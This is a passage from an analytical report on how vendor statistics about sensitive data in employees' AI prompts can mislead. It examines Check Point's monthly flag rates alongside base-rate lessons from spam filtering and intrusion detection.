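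- Response error arises when people lie, exaggerate or misremember. It belongs to surveys, because software logs what people typed and doesn't ask them about it. The detector's mistakes take its place.

A single false entry also distorts a percentage of prompts less than it can distort an average loss. A respondent can invent a loss of any size, but a prompt is either flagged or not, so one wrong flag among a million prompts barely changes the percentage. Raw totals are easier to distort when a single prompt can count many times. One badly written rule at one large customer could add millions of violations to a total like Zscaler's.

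The direction of the error differs too. A loss can't be less than zero but has no upper limit, so Florêncio and Herley argue that false answers always push the estimate up. Which customers, features and tools are selected can make a vendor's rate too high or too low, so a reader who discounts every vendor's number as exaggerated will sometimes make the error worse.

### What vendor data are good for

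Surveys can't replace telemetry. ASIS International's *43 Percent of Workers Plug Sensitive Work Information into AI Tools* describes a poll of 6,500 people in which 43% of AI users said they share sensitive workplace information with AI tools. That figure counts people, not prompts, and leaves out anyone who didn't realise the information was sensitive. Telemetry can show how often employees share sensitive data and where. Cyberhaven estimates that the average employee enters sensitive data into an AI tool once every three days. Harmonic Security found that legal text made up a third of the sensitive material in translation tools, and few employees would think to tell a survey that they had run a contract through a translator.

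A vendor's rate can also be sound for its own customers. If the software logged every prompt in the browsers it covers, the flag rate for those browsers has no sampling error, although the detector may still misclassify prompts. An individual customer can avoid most of the problems in this section by looking at the rate for its own devices.

To apply the rate to a wider population, an analyst would need to reweight it by calculating the rate separately for each kind of customer, then combining the results in the proportions found in that population. Figures from Cyberhaven's *2026 AI Adoption and Risk Report* (2026), a six-month update, can illustrate this, though they cover the use of AI tools, not flags. In June 2026, 42.3% of employees used generative AI web applications at companies with 100 to 1,500 employees, compared with 31.5% at larger ones. The overall figure was 37.7%, which implies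 that the smaller companies accounted for about 57% of the weighting. If they employed only 30% of these workers in the wider population, the reweighted figure would be 34.7%.

Doing the same for a flag rate would be harder. The vendor would have to publish flag rates by company size, industry, country and type of AI tool, all under one definition of "sensitive". The weights would have to be each group's share of all AI prompts, because a bank and a hospital with equal numbers of staff may send very different numbers of prompts. But no vendor can count the prompts at companies it doesn't monitor. Every group in the population would also need enough customers in the data. Cyberhaven's smaller category starts at 100 employees, so no weighting could make its figures cover a firm of 20. If a group with only a handful of customers had a large weight, one unusual customer would distort the national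 estimate, much as a single answer distorted the cybercrime surveys.

Reweighting also assumes that, within each group, customers behave like companies that never bought monitoring. But a company's concern about leaks, which is harder to look up than its size or industry, affects both whether it buys monitoring and how its employees use AI. Testing the assumption would require data from non-customers, for example from a trial that installed the software at randomly chosen companies.

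## What does a rise in the flag rate show?

A vendor whose customers are unlike other companies could still show whether incidents are becoming more common. If the same software scans the same customers every month, its errors stay roughly constant, and a change in the flag rate mostly reflects a change in what people type. Vendors seldom show that these conditions hold. Check Point is a good test case because it has published its rate of high-risk prompts for every month from September 2025 to October 2026, so readers can check its claims about the trend against its own numbers.

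### Check Point's rate since 2025

Check Point itself published most of the figures below, but those for February 2026 and for July 2026 onwards come from press reports on its monthly bulletins. The third column shows the company's own percentage where it gave one, and otherwise 1 divided by the published number. A dash means the bulletin or press report did not include the figure.

| Month | High-risk prompts | As a percentage | Other prompts, potentially sensitive | Organisations affected | Prompts per user |
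|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spring 2025 | 1 in 80 | 1.3% | 7.5% | – | – |
| September 2025 | 1 in 54 | 1.9% | 15% | 91% | – |
| October | 1 in 44 | 2.3% | 19% | 87% | – |
| November | 1 in 35 | 2.9% | 22% | 87% | – |
| December | 1 in 27 | 3.7% | 25% | 91% | 56 |
| January 2026 | 1 in 30 | 3.3% | 16% | 93% | 76 |
| February | 1 in 31 | 3.2% | 16% | 88% | 62 |
| March | 1 in 28 | 3.6% | 17% | 91% | 78 |
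| April | 1 in 28 | 3.6% | 19% | 90% | 77 |
| May | 1 in 25 | 4.0% | 22% | 91% | 70 |
| June | 1 in 26 | 3.9% | 27% | 85% | 78 |
| July | 1 in 36 | 2.8% | 22% | 88% | 95 |
| August | 1 in 43 | 2.3% | – | 86% | 106 |
| September | 1 in 39 | 2.5% | – | – | – |
| October | 1 in 35 | 2.9% | 12% | 90% | 91 |

The first row may not be comparable with the others. Check Point's *AI Security Report 2025* (2025) took its 1 in 80 from a product called GenAI Protect, while Check Point (2025) credited the September bulletin to ThreatCloud AI, a platform that draws on more than 150,000 networks. GenAI Protect may feed its data into that platform, but a reader can't tell whether the two figures cover similar customers. A separate figure gives the next few rows some support. Maintworld's *Cyber Attacks Hit Record Highs as AI Reshapes the Threat Landscape* gives Check Point's rate for an unnamed three-month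 period as 1 in 41, which is close to the average of about 1 in 43 for September to November 2025.

Check Point's monthly bulletins describe high-risk prompts only as those with a high risk of leaking sensitive data, which is vaguer than the definition in its annual report of July 2026. Neither that report's chapter on data leakage nor the nine bulletins on the company's own site for September 2025 to June 2026 mention a change of detector, threshold or customers. Some of these may still have changed, since few companies stop improving a security product for a year.

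### A doubling and a steady climb

In the annual report, Check Point Research wrote that the share of high-risk prompts had doubled from 2% to 4% between October 2025 and May 2026. Check Point's *Global Cyber Attacks Surge in October 2025 Amid Explosive Ransomware Growth* (2025) put October's share at 1 in 44, or 2.3%, and its *Global Cyber Attacks Ease in May 2026* (2026) put May's at 1 in 25, or 4%. That is a rise of 76%, which became a doubling when the company rounded October's figure down to 2%. A caption in the annual report says the doubling happened "in a year", but October to May is seven months.

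The choice of starting month matters even more than the rounding.

| From | To | Change in the high-risk rate |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | May 2026 | +116% |
| October 2025 | May 2026 | +76% |
| December 2025 | May 2026 | +8% |
| May 2026 | August 2026 | −42% |
| August 2026 | October 2026 | +23% |
| November 2025 | October 2026 | 0% |
| October 2025 | October 2026 | +26% |

If the company had started one month earlier, it could have reported a real doubling. But most of the rise was over by the end of the year, when Check Point's *Latin America Sees Sharpest Rise in Cyber Attacks in December 2025* gave a rate of 1 in 27. On 14 July, Check Point Research published its conclusion that organisations had reached "a new, higher baseline". *Cyberattacks & ransomware surge in July, Check Point* (Lagonsin, 2026) later put the rate for that month at 1 in 36. In August it was 1 in 43, about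 the same as the previous October.

The report's figure for AI use has a similar weakness. Prompts per user rose 25% from December to May, from 56 to 70, but Check Point's *Global Cyber Attacks Rise in January 2026 Amid Increasing Ransomware Activity* (2026) gave 76 for January, so use fell 8% from January to May.

With the October 2026 figures, Gibson wrote that the rate had "increased every month in the past quarter", from August to October. Three months contain only two increases, and three different numbers in random order would rise twice in a row one time in six. The August rate was also the lowest since October 2025. The October rate was lower than in every month from December to June, and equal to the 1 in 35 reported in Check Point's *Global Cyber Attacks Increase in November 2025 Driven by Ransomware Surge* (2025).

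Check Point's commentary is a poor guide to the direction of the rate, because it expresses concern whether the rate rises, stays flat or falls. When the rate rose in March, *March 2026 Cyber Threat Landscape Shows No Relief as Ransomware Rebounds* (2026) reported "persistent governance and visibility gaps". When it stayed flat in April, *Cyber Threats Spike in April 2026 as Ransomware Expands* (2026) stated that "exposure risk persists". When it dipped slightly in June, *A New Ransomware Leader Emerges as June 2026 Attack Volumes Climb Worldwide* (2026) described a steady baseline that most organisations still lacked the right controls for.

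The fairest comparison in the table is between October 2025 and October 2026, because it covers a full year and compares the same season. The flag rate rose moderately over that year, with a higher peak in between.

### Five possible causes

A flag rate can rise for at least five reasons:

- More of the prompts are incidents.
- The vendor has a new detector, or has moved the threshold of the old one.
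- The vendor has gained, lost or grown with particular customers.
- The same customers use AI for different things.
- The vendor has changed its definition of what it counts.

The flag rate can rise because there are more incidents, which is how most readers interpret it, or because the detector has changed. The detector in the first section's example flagged 2% of units when 0.5% were incidents. If an update raised its false-positive rate from 1.6% to 3.6%, the flag rate would double to 4% with no increase in incidents. If the detector stayed the same, incidents would have to rise sixfold, from 0.5% to about 3.1% of units, for the flag rate to reach 4%, because most of the original flags were false and would not increase with incidents.

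Moving a threshold can raise the flag rate just as much. If Check Point had reclassified one in eleven of October 2026's potentially sensitive prompts as high-risk, the high-risk rate would have been 4.0%, matching the peak in May.

Check Point Research reported that detections of long malicious prompts rose about fivefold between March and May 2026, to nearly 1% of all prompts. A real increase of that size is plausible because attackers share techniques and can adopt a new one within weeks. But a new detection rule could produce the same rise in detections.

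### Two groups whose rates never change

A change in a vendor's customer mix can double its flag rate even if the detector is perfect and nobody's behaviour changes. Suppose 1% of prompts from customers in group A are high risk, compared with 6% in group B, and these rates stay constant.

| | Group A's share of prompts | Group B's share of prompts | Overall rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 80% | 20% | 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 6% = 2% |
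| After | 40% | 60% | 0.4 × 1% + 0.6 × 6% = 4% |

The overall rate can rise even when every customer's rate falls. If group A had cut its rate to 0.8% and group B to 5%, the overall rate after the shift would still have risen from 2% to 3.3%.

Check Point has customers that differ as much as A and B. From January to May 2026, its rate was 0.65% in information technology and 5.91% in business services. A shift in traffic as large as the example's would be unusual within seven months, but every ten percentage points of traffic that moved from A to B would add half a point to the overall rate. A few large consultancies switching on the product could have that effect.

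Rates for separate groups can help test this explanation. Between June and August 2026, the rate fell from 3.9% to 2.3% globally, and it also fell in all four regions for which Check Point gave figures. The August figures come from *Check Point warns of rising attacks & AI data leak risk* (Lagonsin, 2026).

| Region | June | August |
|---|---|---|
| Latin America | 5.2% | 3.5% |
| Europe | 3.9% | 1.8% |
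| North America | 3.6% | 2.5% |
| Asia-Pacific | 3.5% | 2.0% |

A shift of traffic between regions can't explain a fall in every region. A shift between industries within each region could, and so could a new detector, which would affect all regions at once. Summer holidays could also contribute, though they would not explain a fall in much of Latin America.

These regional figures also show the risk of explaining a ranking before it has proved stable. Europe had the highest rate from January to May, and Check Point Research took this as a sign that regulation alone doesn't prevent risky AI use. By August Europe had the lowest rate of the four regions. That change in rank is not good evidence that European regulation started working in July, and the earlier ranking was no better evidence for Check Point Research's conclusion.

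### More prompts, or fewer risky ones?

Customers can also change what they use AI for. If employees who mainly used a chatbot for contracts start asking it for recipes too, the share of high-risk prompts falls even though they paste in as many contracts as before. Multiplying Check Point's rate by the number of prompts per user gives the number of high-risk prompts per user, which separates a change in risky use from a change in other use, provided Check Point calculated both figures for the same users.

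| Per user per month | June | August | October |
|---|---|---|---|
| All prompts | 78 | 106 | 91 |
| High-risk prompts | 3.0 | 2.5 | 2.6 |
| Other prompts | 75.0 | 103.5 | 88.4 |

From June to August, the high-risk rate fell by 40%, but the number of high-risk prompts per user fell by only 18%. The rest of the fall came from the average user sending about 28 more prompts of other kinds. From August to October, high-risk prompts per user rose by about 5%, while the rate rose by 23%. Most of that rise in the rate therefore came from employees sending fewer prompts of other kinds.

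In every month from March to October for which both figures are available, the average user sent between 2.5 and 3.0 high-risk prompts, while the share of prompts flagged as high-risk ranged from 2.3% to 4.0%. The number per user probably matters more to a company worried about leaks, because additional harmless prompts lower the rate without making a leaked secret any safer. The total number of high-risk prompts across all customers may still have grown with the number of users, which Check Point does not give.

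### Signs of a changed measurement

Between July and October 2026, the share of potentially sensitive prompts fell from 22% to 12%, while the high-risk rate barely moved. Together, the two classes made up about 25% of prompts in July and 15% in October, so the same October data could have supported the headline that risky and possibly risky prompts had fallen by 40% since July.

If employees had become more careful, both classes would probably have shrunk. Redefining "potentially sensitive", or raising its threshold, would shrink only that class. The same pattern appeared at New Year, when the potentially sensitive share dropped from 25% to 16% in a month and the high-risk rate fell only from 3.7% to 3.3%. Harmless new uses don't explain either drop well, because they would dilute both classes equally.

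It is unclear from the examples what belongs in the potentially sensitive class. The September 2025 bulletin listed customer data, internal communications and code. For February 2026, CIO&Leader's *Are your GenAI prompts leaking company secrets?* (2026) listed internal documents, credentials and customer data. A working password seems high risk under any definition, so either the lower class is for prompts where the software is unsure, or the journalist's summary mixed the two classes.

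The June 2026 figures give the clearest sign that something other than employees' behaviour changed. The rate for information technology companies was 0.65% from January to May and 4.1% in June. A gradual rise can't explain this. Even if May had a fifth of the industry's prompts from those five months and all of its high-risk ones, the May rate would have been only 3.25%. In June, the average number of AI tools per organisation fell from nine to seven, and the share of organisations affected fell from 91% to 85%. Healthcare, which was not among the ten industries in the annual report's chart, had the highest rate, at 5.7%.

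IT workers probably did not become six times as careless in a month. Check Point may have gained new customers, moved existing ones into different industry categories or begun to flag more kinds of technical text. Yet the global rate hardly moved, from 1 in 25 to 1 in 26, and Check Point wrote that exposure had "held roughly steady". A stable global rate is therefore not evidence that Check Point measured it the same way in both months.

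### Why "90% of organisations" hardly moves

Check Point's bulletins usually pair the rate with the share of organisations that had at least one high-risk prompt during the month, which was 90% in October 2026. That share mostly reflects how many prompts a company sends, so it can be high even when only 1 in 35 prompts is high risk. At 91 prompts per user, a firm with 50 users sends 4,550 a month, and about 130 of them would be high risk at that rate.

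The 10% of organisations with no high-risk prompts are harder to explain. They may use AI very little, although the figure covers only regular users. Their software may block or ignore certain kinds of data. Or high-risk prompts may be concentrated in certain companies, in which case the average rate describes few companies well. Rates for each company would help distinguish between these possibilities.

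When the share of affected organisations is this close to 100%, it is of little use for following a trend. If the 50-user firm cut its rate to a tenth of its current level, it would still expect 13 high-risk prompts a month and would almost certainly remain among the affected organisations. In Check Point's data, the share of organisations fell from 91% in September 2025 to 85% in June 2026, while the rate of high-risk prompts rose from 1.9% to 3.9%.

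The same applies to figures for types of data. Financial information appeared in prompts at 71% of organisations in October but, as Gibson notes, this does not show how many prompts contained it. The denominator may also vary. Personal data appeared at 80% of organisations in June and 57% in August, but Lagonsin describes the August figures as shares of the organisations where Check Point found sensitive data. If that is accurate, 57% of the 86% affected is 49% of all organisations, and the fall since June is larger than it looks.

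### Chats compared with searches

Comparing two channels, such as chatbots and search engines, raises the same problems as comparing two months. Securly flagged 2% of AI interactions and 0.4% of web searches, but its detection effort was new for AI and long established for search. According to Klein, Securly first let districts set limits on students' AI use in November 2025, and the data begin on 1 December.

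A difference in units could explain the entire fivefold gap. Klein gives the 2% as a share of "interactions", and Securly's published counts suggest these are whole conversations. If they are, and each contained about five prompts on average, the software flagged about 0.4% of prompts, the same share as for searches.

The difference between the two flag rates could also come entirely from the detectors. If 0.3% of both conversations and searches were incidents, and both detectors caught 80% of them, false-positive rates of 1.8% for conversations and 0.16% for searches would produce the published figures.

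A third possibility is that students reveal more in chats than in searches. For example, the student who asked a chatbot about suicide had first looked up nerves in the arm. Those searches could have come from a biology lesson, but the question to the chatbot was explicit. If students are often more explicit with chatbots, the detector will catch more of the distress in chats, even if students are equally distressed when they search. Securly could test these explanations by having the same reviewers read random samples of chats and searches from the same students, without knowing which items the software had flagged.

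### When someone traces the cause

The National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), which collects reports of child sexual abuse material in the United States, received about 67,000 reports related to AI in 2024 and more than a million in 2025. Bloomberg reported in January 2026 that the vast majority of the 2025 reports came from Amazon, which had scanned data it collected for training AI models. The jump therefore mainly shows that one company searched a very large body of material and reported what it found. AI-generated abuse material may well have increased too, but the total is a poor measure of that increase. Readers could learn that one company caused most of the jump because NCMEC knows who sends each report. If a vendor pools its customers' flags into one rate, readers can't tell whether a rise came from one customer.

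A breakdown of alerts by outcome can also help. The Hacker News' *When the Whole Company Adopts AI* (2026) reported that AI-related alerts to corporate security teams rose by 685% from February to June 2026, and that 94.1% of alerts were noise and 5.8% were genuine risks. For every 100 alerts in February, there were 785 in June. If the 5.8% applies to June, about 46 of those 785 were genuine. That would be a large increase if six of February's 100 alerts were genuine, and a decrease if more than 46 were. A reader needs the genuine share for both months to know whether the danger grew.

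### What would make a trend credible

A vendor could help readers most by keeping one version of its detector unchanged and using it only to measure trends. Customers want the newest version for their alerts, but the vendor could run the old one in the background on a sample of their prompts. When the vendor replaces the measuring version, it should run the old and new versions on the same month's prompts. If the old version flags 2.5% and the new one 3.5%, readers know that one percentage point of any rise comes from the update.

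With a frozen detector, a vendor can estimate a change in the base rate without knowing the base rate itself. Let *f*₁ and *f*₂ be the flag rates in two months, and π₁ and π₂ the base rates. If sensitivity *s* and the false-positive rate *a* stay the same, subtracting one month's flag-rate equation from the other's gives:

π₂ − π₁ = (*f*₂ − *f*₁) / (*s* − *a*)

Suppose the flag rate rises from 2% to 4% from one month to the next, and tests have shown only that *s* − *a* is between 0.5 and 0.9. The share of true incidents must then have risen by 2.2 to 4 percentage points. False flags largely cancel out of this comparison if their number per 100 harmless prompts is the same in both months.

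The formula fails if the false-positive rate changes, which can happen even if the software stays the same. For example, if employees start using AI to write training material about data protection, the same detector may wrongly flag much of it. Reviewers would need to check a small random sample of prompts every few months to notice the change.

The vendor should also follow a fixed panel of customers from month to month. When some leave, it can compare each pair of months using only the customers present in both. Companies that joined in 2025 may come to differ from those that join later, so the vendor needs to add new members from time to time and publish the rate with and without them. Large customers in the panel can still grow faster than small ones. The vendor could remove the part of this effect that comes from shifts between industries by calculating a rate for each industry and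 combining the rates with the same weights every month.

Check Point already has most of the data for this. For the companies that were customers in both October 2025 and October 2026, it could publish the number of prompts, users and high-risk prompts in each month. If it still has the software version from October 2025 and a lawful store of old prompts, it could also run one detector over both months' prompts. If not, the counts for those companies would still show how much of the 26% rise remains once new customers are left out.

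## What do spam filtering and intrusion detection teach about base rates?

Spam filters and intrusion detection systems, which search a network's traffic and logs for signs of a break-in, have a much longer record than monitors of AI use. Both make the same errors as an AI monitor, but their base rates are very different from each other. Spam can make up most of a person's email, while a break-in may leave traces in only 20 out of a million log entries.

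### Where vendors count the spam

A vendor's figure for the share of mail that is spam depends on the stage at which it counts. A mail service can refuse connections from addresses known for sending spam before any message arrives, filter the messages that get through, and later remove some that have already reached the inbox.

Suppose senders try to deliver 1,000 messages, of which 900 are spam. The server refuses the connections for 800 of these, and the filter catches 95 of the remaining 100 spam messages.

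| Point of counting | Messages | Spam | Spam share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempted deliveries | 1,000 | 900 | 90% |
| After connection blocking | 200 | 100 | 50% |
| In the inbox | 105 | 5 | 4.8% |

A vendor could truthfully publish any of the three as its spam share. The first is the hardest to measure because a server that refuses a connection never receives the messages, so the vendor has to estimate how many there would have been.

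Even customers can find it hard to tell what a count includes. In a Microsoft forum question titled *EdgeBlockSpam and SpamDetections*, HathMH (2022) needed a monthly total of blocked spam and asked whether one of Microsoft's two categories included the other. A Microsoft employee replied that some of the spam detections came from "Edge protection", which blocks mail based on the reputation of the sender's address or domain.

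A good filter can also look bad because of where its catches are counted. Microsoft reports that from November 2025 to January 2026 its Defender software removed an average of 70.8% of the malicious mail found in the inbox. That percentage covers only mail that earlier checks had let through. If those checks had stopped 99% of malicious mail, the two stages together would have stopped about 99.7%.

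The customer base matters for email as it does for AI monitoring. Microsoft's *Spam continues to drop* charted the mail its service received over three and a half years. The amount of good mail kept rising, mainly because Microsoft had gained customers. A reader who took the chart to represent all email would have mistaken Microsoft's growth for a global trend.

### Separate error rates for spam and wanted mail

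Cormack and Lynam's *TREC 2005 Spam Track Overview* describes a public test of 53 spam filters on eight collections of email. TREC is a series of evaluations of software that searches and sorts text. Each filter received the messages in chronological order, classified each one as spam or wanted, and received the correct answer before the next message.

Cormack and Lynam reported the share of wanted mail that a filter sent to the spam folder (its false-positive rate) and the share of spam that it let through (100% minus its sensitivity). They left out accuracy, the share of all messages classified correctly, because losing a wanted message is usually much worse than seeing an unwanted one. They compared the two error rates to a car's safety and fuel consumption, which a buyer wants to know separately.

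The table shows the results of one of the best filters, from the Jozef Stefan Institute, on four mail collections. Three of the collections each contain one person's mail. The last two columns are calculated from the published error rates and message counts.

| Collection | Spam share | Wanted mail flagged | Spam missed | Flag rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public collection | 57.3% | 0.23% | 0.95% | 56.8% | 99.8% |
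| Mr X | 81.6% | 1.52% | 0.34% | 81.6% | 99.7% |
| S. B. | 11.1% | 0.16% | 11.74% | 9.9% | 98.6% |
| T. M. | 11.5% | 0.36% | 3.43% | 11.4% | 97.2% |

The flag rate is close to the true spam share in every row. If a vendor of this filter had published only the flag rate, readers would have had a good estimate of how much spam its customers received. They would have learned little about anyone else's mail, since spam made up 82% of Mr X's mail and 11% of S. B.'s. T. M.'s collection leaves out the spam that Gmail had already removed, so its spam share partly reflects what remained after blocking.

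Spam filter vendors have sometimes reported false positives as a share of all email, including spam, which can't produce a false positive. Softpedia's *To help business customers fight the deluge of spam* reports that Microsoft advertised one false positive for every 250,000 emails filtered. Virus Bulletin's *Microsoft Forefront Protection 2010 for Exchange Server* lists independent tests of a related Microsoft product. In one test, the filter blocked five wanted messages (0.23% of wanted mail) and missed 168 spam messages (0.07% of spam), which implies totals of about 2,200 wanted messages and 240,000 spam messages. The five false positives were therefore about 1 in 430 wanted messages, or about 1 in 48,000 emails.

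### Why spam filters can be so precise

High precision comes partly from the base rate. In T. M.'s mail, the filter flagged about 540 wanted messages but also caught nearly 19,000 spam messages, so less than 3% of its flags were wrong.

Spam filters also have plenty of examples to learn from. Mr X received 40,048 spam messages in about eight months, and the filter in the table missed 0.3% of them. The same filter missed 12% of S. B.'s 775 spam messages. It learns as it goes, so it had far less to learn from in S. B.'s mailbox, though that spam may also have been harder to recognise.

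Email users also correct the filter, by reporting spam in the inbox or moving wanted messages out of the spam folder. The 2005 test was generous because it gave filters the correct answer after every message, while real users may never look in the spam folder. Cormack's *TREC 2006 Spam Track Overview* describes a test the following year that modelled two forms of feedback, one of which was immediate correction.

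Users' corrections can miss many of a spam filter's mistakes, as Mr X's mailbox shows. He reported the mistakes he noticed, which left a record of every message as spam or wanted. Cormack and Lynam ran several filters over his mail and had a person re-examine each message on which a filter and the record disagreed. They found 421 spam messages recorded as wanted and eight wanted messages recorded as spam. If they had scored the filters against the original record, they would have counted a false positive each time a filter correctly caught one of the 421. For the best filters, this would have raised the apparent number of false positives more than tenfold.

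*The TREC 2005 Spam Filter Evaluation Track* (Virus Bulletin, 2006) warns that a lack of complaints is not enough to show that a filter was right. It would therefore be a mistake for a monitoring vendor to treat every flag its customers never dispute as correct. The article also warns against deleting messages that are hard to classify, since that can make filters look better than they are.

Some messages were hard to classify even for people with time to investigate. The public TREC collection includes about 43,000 messages from the energy company Enron, which a US regulator released after an investigation. Reviewers first judged many betting-pool announcements, stock tips and religious mailings to be spam, then reversed the decision when they found signs that employees had subscribed. Radicati Group's *An Analyst Review of Hotmail Anti Spam Technology* (2010) calls such borderline commercial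 mail "graymail". *SpamOrHam* (Graham-Cumming, 2006) describes a website that asked the public to check the TREC labels by voting on messages.

### When two log entries in 100,000 matter

Axelsson, in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, worked out what happens when incidents are rare. He imagined a small computer installation with a couple of dozen users, whose machines write about 1,000,000 audit records, or log entries, a day. His calculation runs as follows:

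1. Two attempted intrusions a day, each affecting ten records, leave traces in 20 records.
2. The base rate is 20 out of 1,000,000, or 0.00002.
3. If the detector has sensitivity *s* and false-positive rate *a*, the share of alarms that are real is 0.00002*s* / (0.00002*s* + 0.99998*a*).

Axelsson also grouped the records into events of ten, which gives 100,000 events a day, two of them intrusions. The table applies his formula to several false-positive rates.

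| False-positive rate | False alarms a day | Precision if the detector catches every intrusion | Precision if it catches 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1,000 | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 100 | 2% | 1.4% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10 | 17% | 12% |
| 1 in 50,000 | 2 | 50% | 41% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 | 67% | 58% |

When intrusions are very rare, about 98 of every 100 alarms would be false even if a detector wrongly flagged only 1 harmless event in 1,000. At that false-positive rate, raising sensitivity from 70% to 100% lifts precision only from 1.4% to 2%. Cutting the false-positive rate to 1 in 100,000 lifts precision to at least 58%.

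The calculation shows that when incidents are rare, most flags are real only if the false-positive rate is lower than the base rate multiplied by the sensitivity. The detector in the first section's example had a false-positive rate of 1.6% and would have needed one below about 0.4% for most of its flags to be real.

The spam filter from the TREC table wrongly flagged 0.23% of wanted mail in the public collection and missed 0.95% of the spam, which gave it a precision of 99.8%. With the same error rates and Axelsson's base rate for this installation, its precision would be below 1%.

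When incidents are rare, the share of unflagged events that were harmless is also a worthless measure of monitoring software. Suppose a vendor announces that this share is 99.99%. At Axelsson's base rate, software that never flagged anything would score slightly higher, at 99.998%.

Axelsson chose his base rate by judgment and called such probabilities subjective, so the table describes a hypothetical network. In published tests, some real detectors came close to his requirement, but others produced so many false alarms that only between 1 in 10 and 1 in 1,000 of their alarms would have been real. He expected the problem to get worse, because faster computers would produce more records without a matching rise in intrusions. The same could happen with monitoring of AI agents. If agents take ten times as many steps to do the same work but misbehave the same number of times, the base rate per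 step falls to a tenth.

### A false-alarm rate of 0.1%, but of what?

DARPA, the US military's research agency, wanted the intrusion detectors it funded to have a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. MIT's Lincoln Laboratory tested them in 1998 and 1999. McHugh objected in *Testing Intrusion Detection Systems* that the target meant little until DARPA specified "0.1% of what".

McHugh wanted the unit of analysis to be the body of data on which a detector bases one decision. A simple detector may check each packet, one of the small pieces into which a network divides data, for suspicious text, so it makes one decision per packet. Another may follow a whole session between two computers before deciding. Suppose a day's traffic consists of 1,000,000 packets in 10,000 sessions, nearly all harmless, and a detector raises 100 false alarms in 100 different sessions. Its false-alarm rate is a tenth of DARPA's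 target if measured per packet (0.01%), but ten times the target if measured per session (1%).

A detector could also meet the target and still produce more alarms than staff can handle. With a million decisions a day, a false alarm rate of 0.1% produces about 1,000 false alarms. McHugh calculated that if staff can handle 100 alarms a day, up to five of them real, the false alarm rate must be 0.0095% or less.

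Lincoln Laboratory also reported false alarms per day, which avoids choosing a unit but makes the result depend on how much traffic the network carries. McHugh estimated the test traffic at a few tens of kilobits per second, but found roughly 10 megabits per second at one university engineering school with about 1,000 machines. He thought realistic traffic could increase daily false alarms ten to a hundred times. A vendor's "alerts per school per week" has the same weakness, since a large school that uses AI heavily will have more alerts than a small one even if their students behave identically.

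The test traffic was also artificial. Real networks carry malformed packets and sudden floods of data from badly written software, which can look like attacks. McHugh found no published evidence that the laboratory's harmless traffic set off false alarms as often as real traffic would, so he gave the false-alarm results little weight. The mix of attacks was also unrealistic, because the testers used similar numbers of several kinds. In practice, probes, which search for weak points without breaking in, were by far the most common.

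Even the definition of an attack was unclear. Harmless software also probes other machines, and the 1998 test had no written security policy separating permitted from forbidden probing. A detector that ignored a short probe might have missed an attack or correctly ignored normal activity.

McHugh relied on the published record and acknowledged that fuller documentation might answer some of his criticisms. He called the evaluation the only large-scale attempt he knew of at an objective test. Few vendors of AI monitoring have published enough about their own tests for anyone to write a similar critique.

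Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson later asked in *Outside the Closed World* (2010) why machine learning had succeeded in areas such as spam filtering but was rarely used in practice for anomaly detection, which learns what normal traffic looks like and flags departures from it. They gave several reasons. Each false alarm takes an analyst's time, and one missed intrusion can do great damage. Examples of attacks are scarce, while spam filters can be trained on large collections of both spam and wanted mail. Normal traffic varies so much that unusual activity is common and usually harmless, and an alarm may not explain why the activity it flags matters. Researchers also struggle to get realistic data for a sound test. An AI monitor that flags unusual behaviour would face most of these problems. For example, an employee who suddenly uploads ten times as many files as usual may be stealing them or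 may have a deadline.

### Correct alarms that nobody needs

Large organisations often have a security operations centre, a team that watches for attacks and investigates alarms. For *99% False Positives*, Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022) surveyed 20 people who work in such centres and interviewed 21 from seven centres. Fourteen of the 20 agreed that their tools frequently produce false positives, and two disagreed. One respondent said that 1 in 100 alerts investigated was a real threat, and another said 50 in 200 were.

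The 99% in the title comes from one interviewee, who said that "99% of the alarms we generate are false positives". This is an analyst's unmeasured impression of one workplace. The researchers recruited participants through their own contacts and senior managers, and most of the centres were in the security industry in Europe, so their figures can't show how common false alarms are elsewhere.

The interviews are more useful for understanding what analysts mean by a false positive. Alahmadi and colleagues separate false alarms, where no security event occurred, from benign triggers, where the software correctly found what its rule describes but the organisation has a legitimate reason for it. For example, a rule may flag outdated versions of Java at a company that knowingly keeps them to run old software. One analyst had a customer whose sales of a "drop table", apparently a piece of furniture,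 set off an alarm every time because the same words are a command for deleting part of a database. Such a case can be hard to classify, since the words matched the rule but had nothing to do with security.

This distinction lets a vendor and its customer report very different precision for the same alerts. Suppose that out of 1,000 alerts, 10 are real threats, 890 are benign triggers and 100 are false alarms. The vendor can say that 90% of its alerts were correct, and the customer can say that 99% were useless. In AI monitoring, an employee might cause a benign trigger by sending customer records to an AI tool the company has approved for that purpose. The software correctly detects the records, but no breach has taken place.

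Differences in how analysts count benign triggers may also explain why studies disagree about false positives. Alahmadi and colleagues cite earlier research in which analysts did not regard false positives as a major problem. Analysts who count only the detector's errors will report far fewer false positives than those who count every alert that needed no action. A vendor can reduce false alarms by improving its detector, but to reduce benign triggers it must know each customer's rules and habits.

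### What tired reviewers do to the statistics

Alert fatigue is the decline in reviewers' attention when most of the alerts they see need no action. Axelsson found no experiments on it in computer security, but studies of people who supervise power stations, factories and ships suggested that most would lose faith in an alarm system long before half of its alarms were false. He also cited old advice that burglars should break in during working hours, when staff are used to false alarms.

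Alahmadi and colleagues open with the 2013 breach at Target, an American retailer. Newly installed software detected the attackers' malware and raised an alarm. Target's security team in Bangalore passed the alarm on to the team in Minneapolis, which took no action, and the attackers stole customers' credit card data. Previous false alarms may have made the Minneapolis team sceptical, but nobody can be sure that this is why it didn't act.

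Some centres judge analysts by how many alerts they close, which rewards closing them quickly. Analysts who work for outside customers can face the opposite pressure. One interviewee said they forward many doubtful alarms because they are afraid of missing a real one. Both habits distort the record that a vendor might later use to calculate precision.

Suppose a monitor produces 1,000 alerts a week, of which 100 are real, and reviewers have time to read only 400, which they choose at random. They close the other 600 unread as false positives. In the second row, both the alerts and the real incidents double.

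| | Alerts | Real incidents among them | Alerts read | Incidents confirmed | Recorded precision | True precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First week | 1,000 | 100 | 400 | 40 | 4% | 10% |
| Later week | 2,000 | 200 | 400 | 40 | 2% | 10% |

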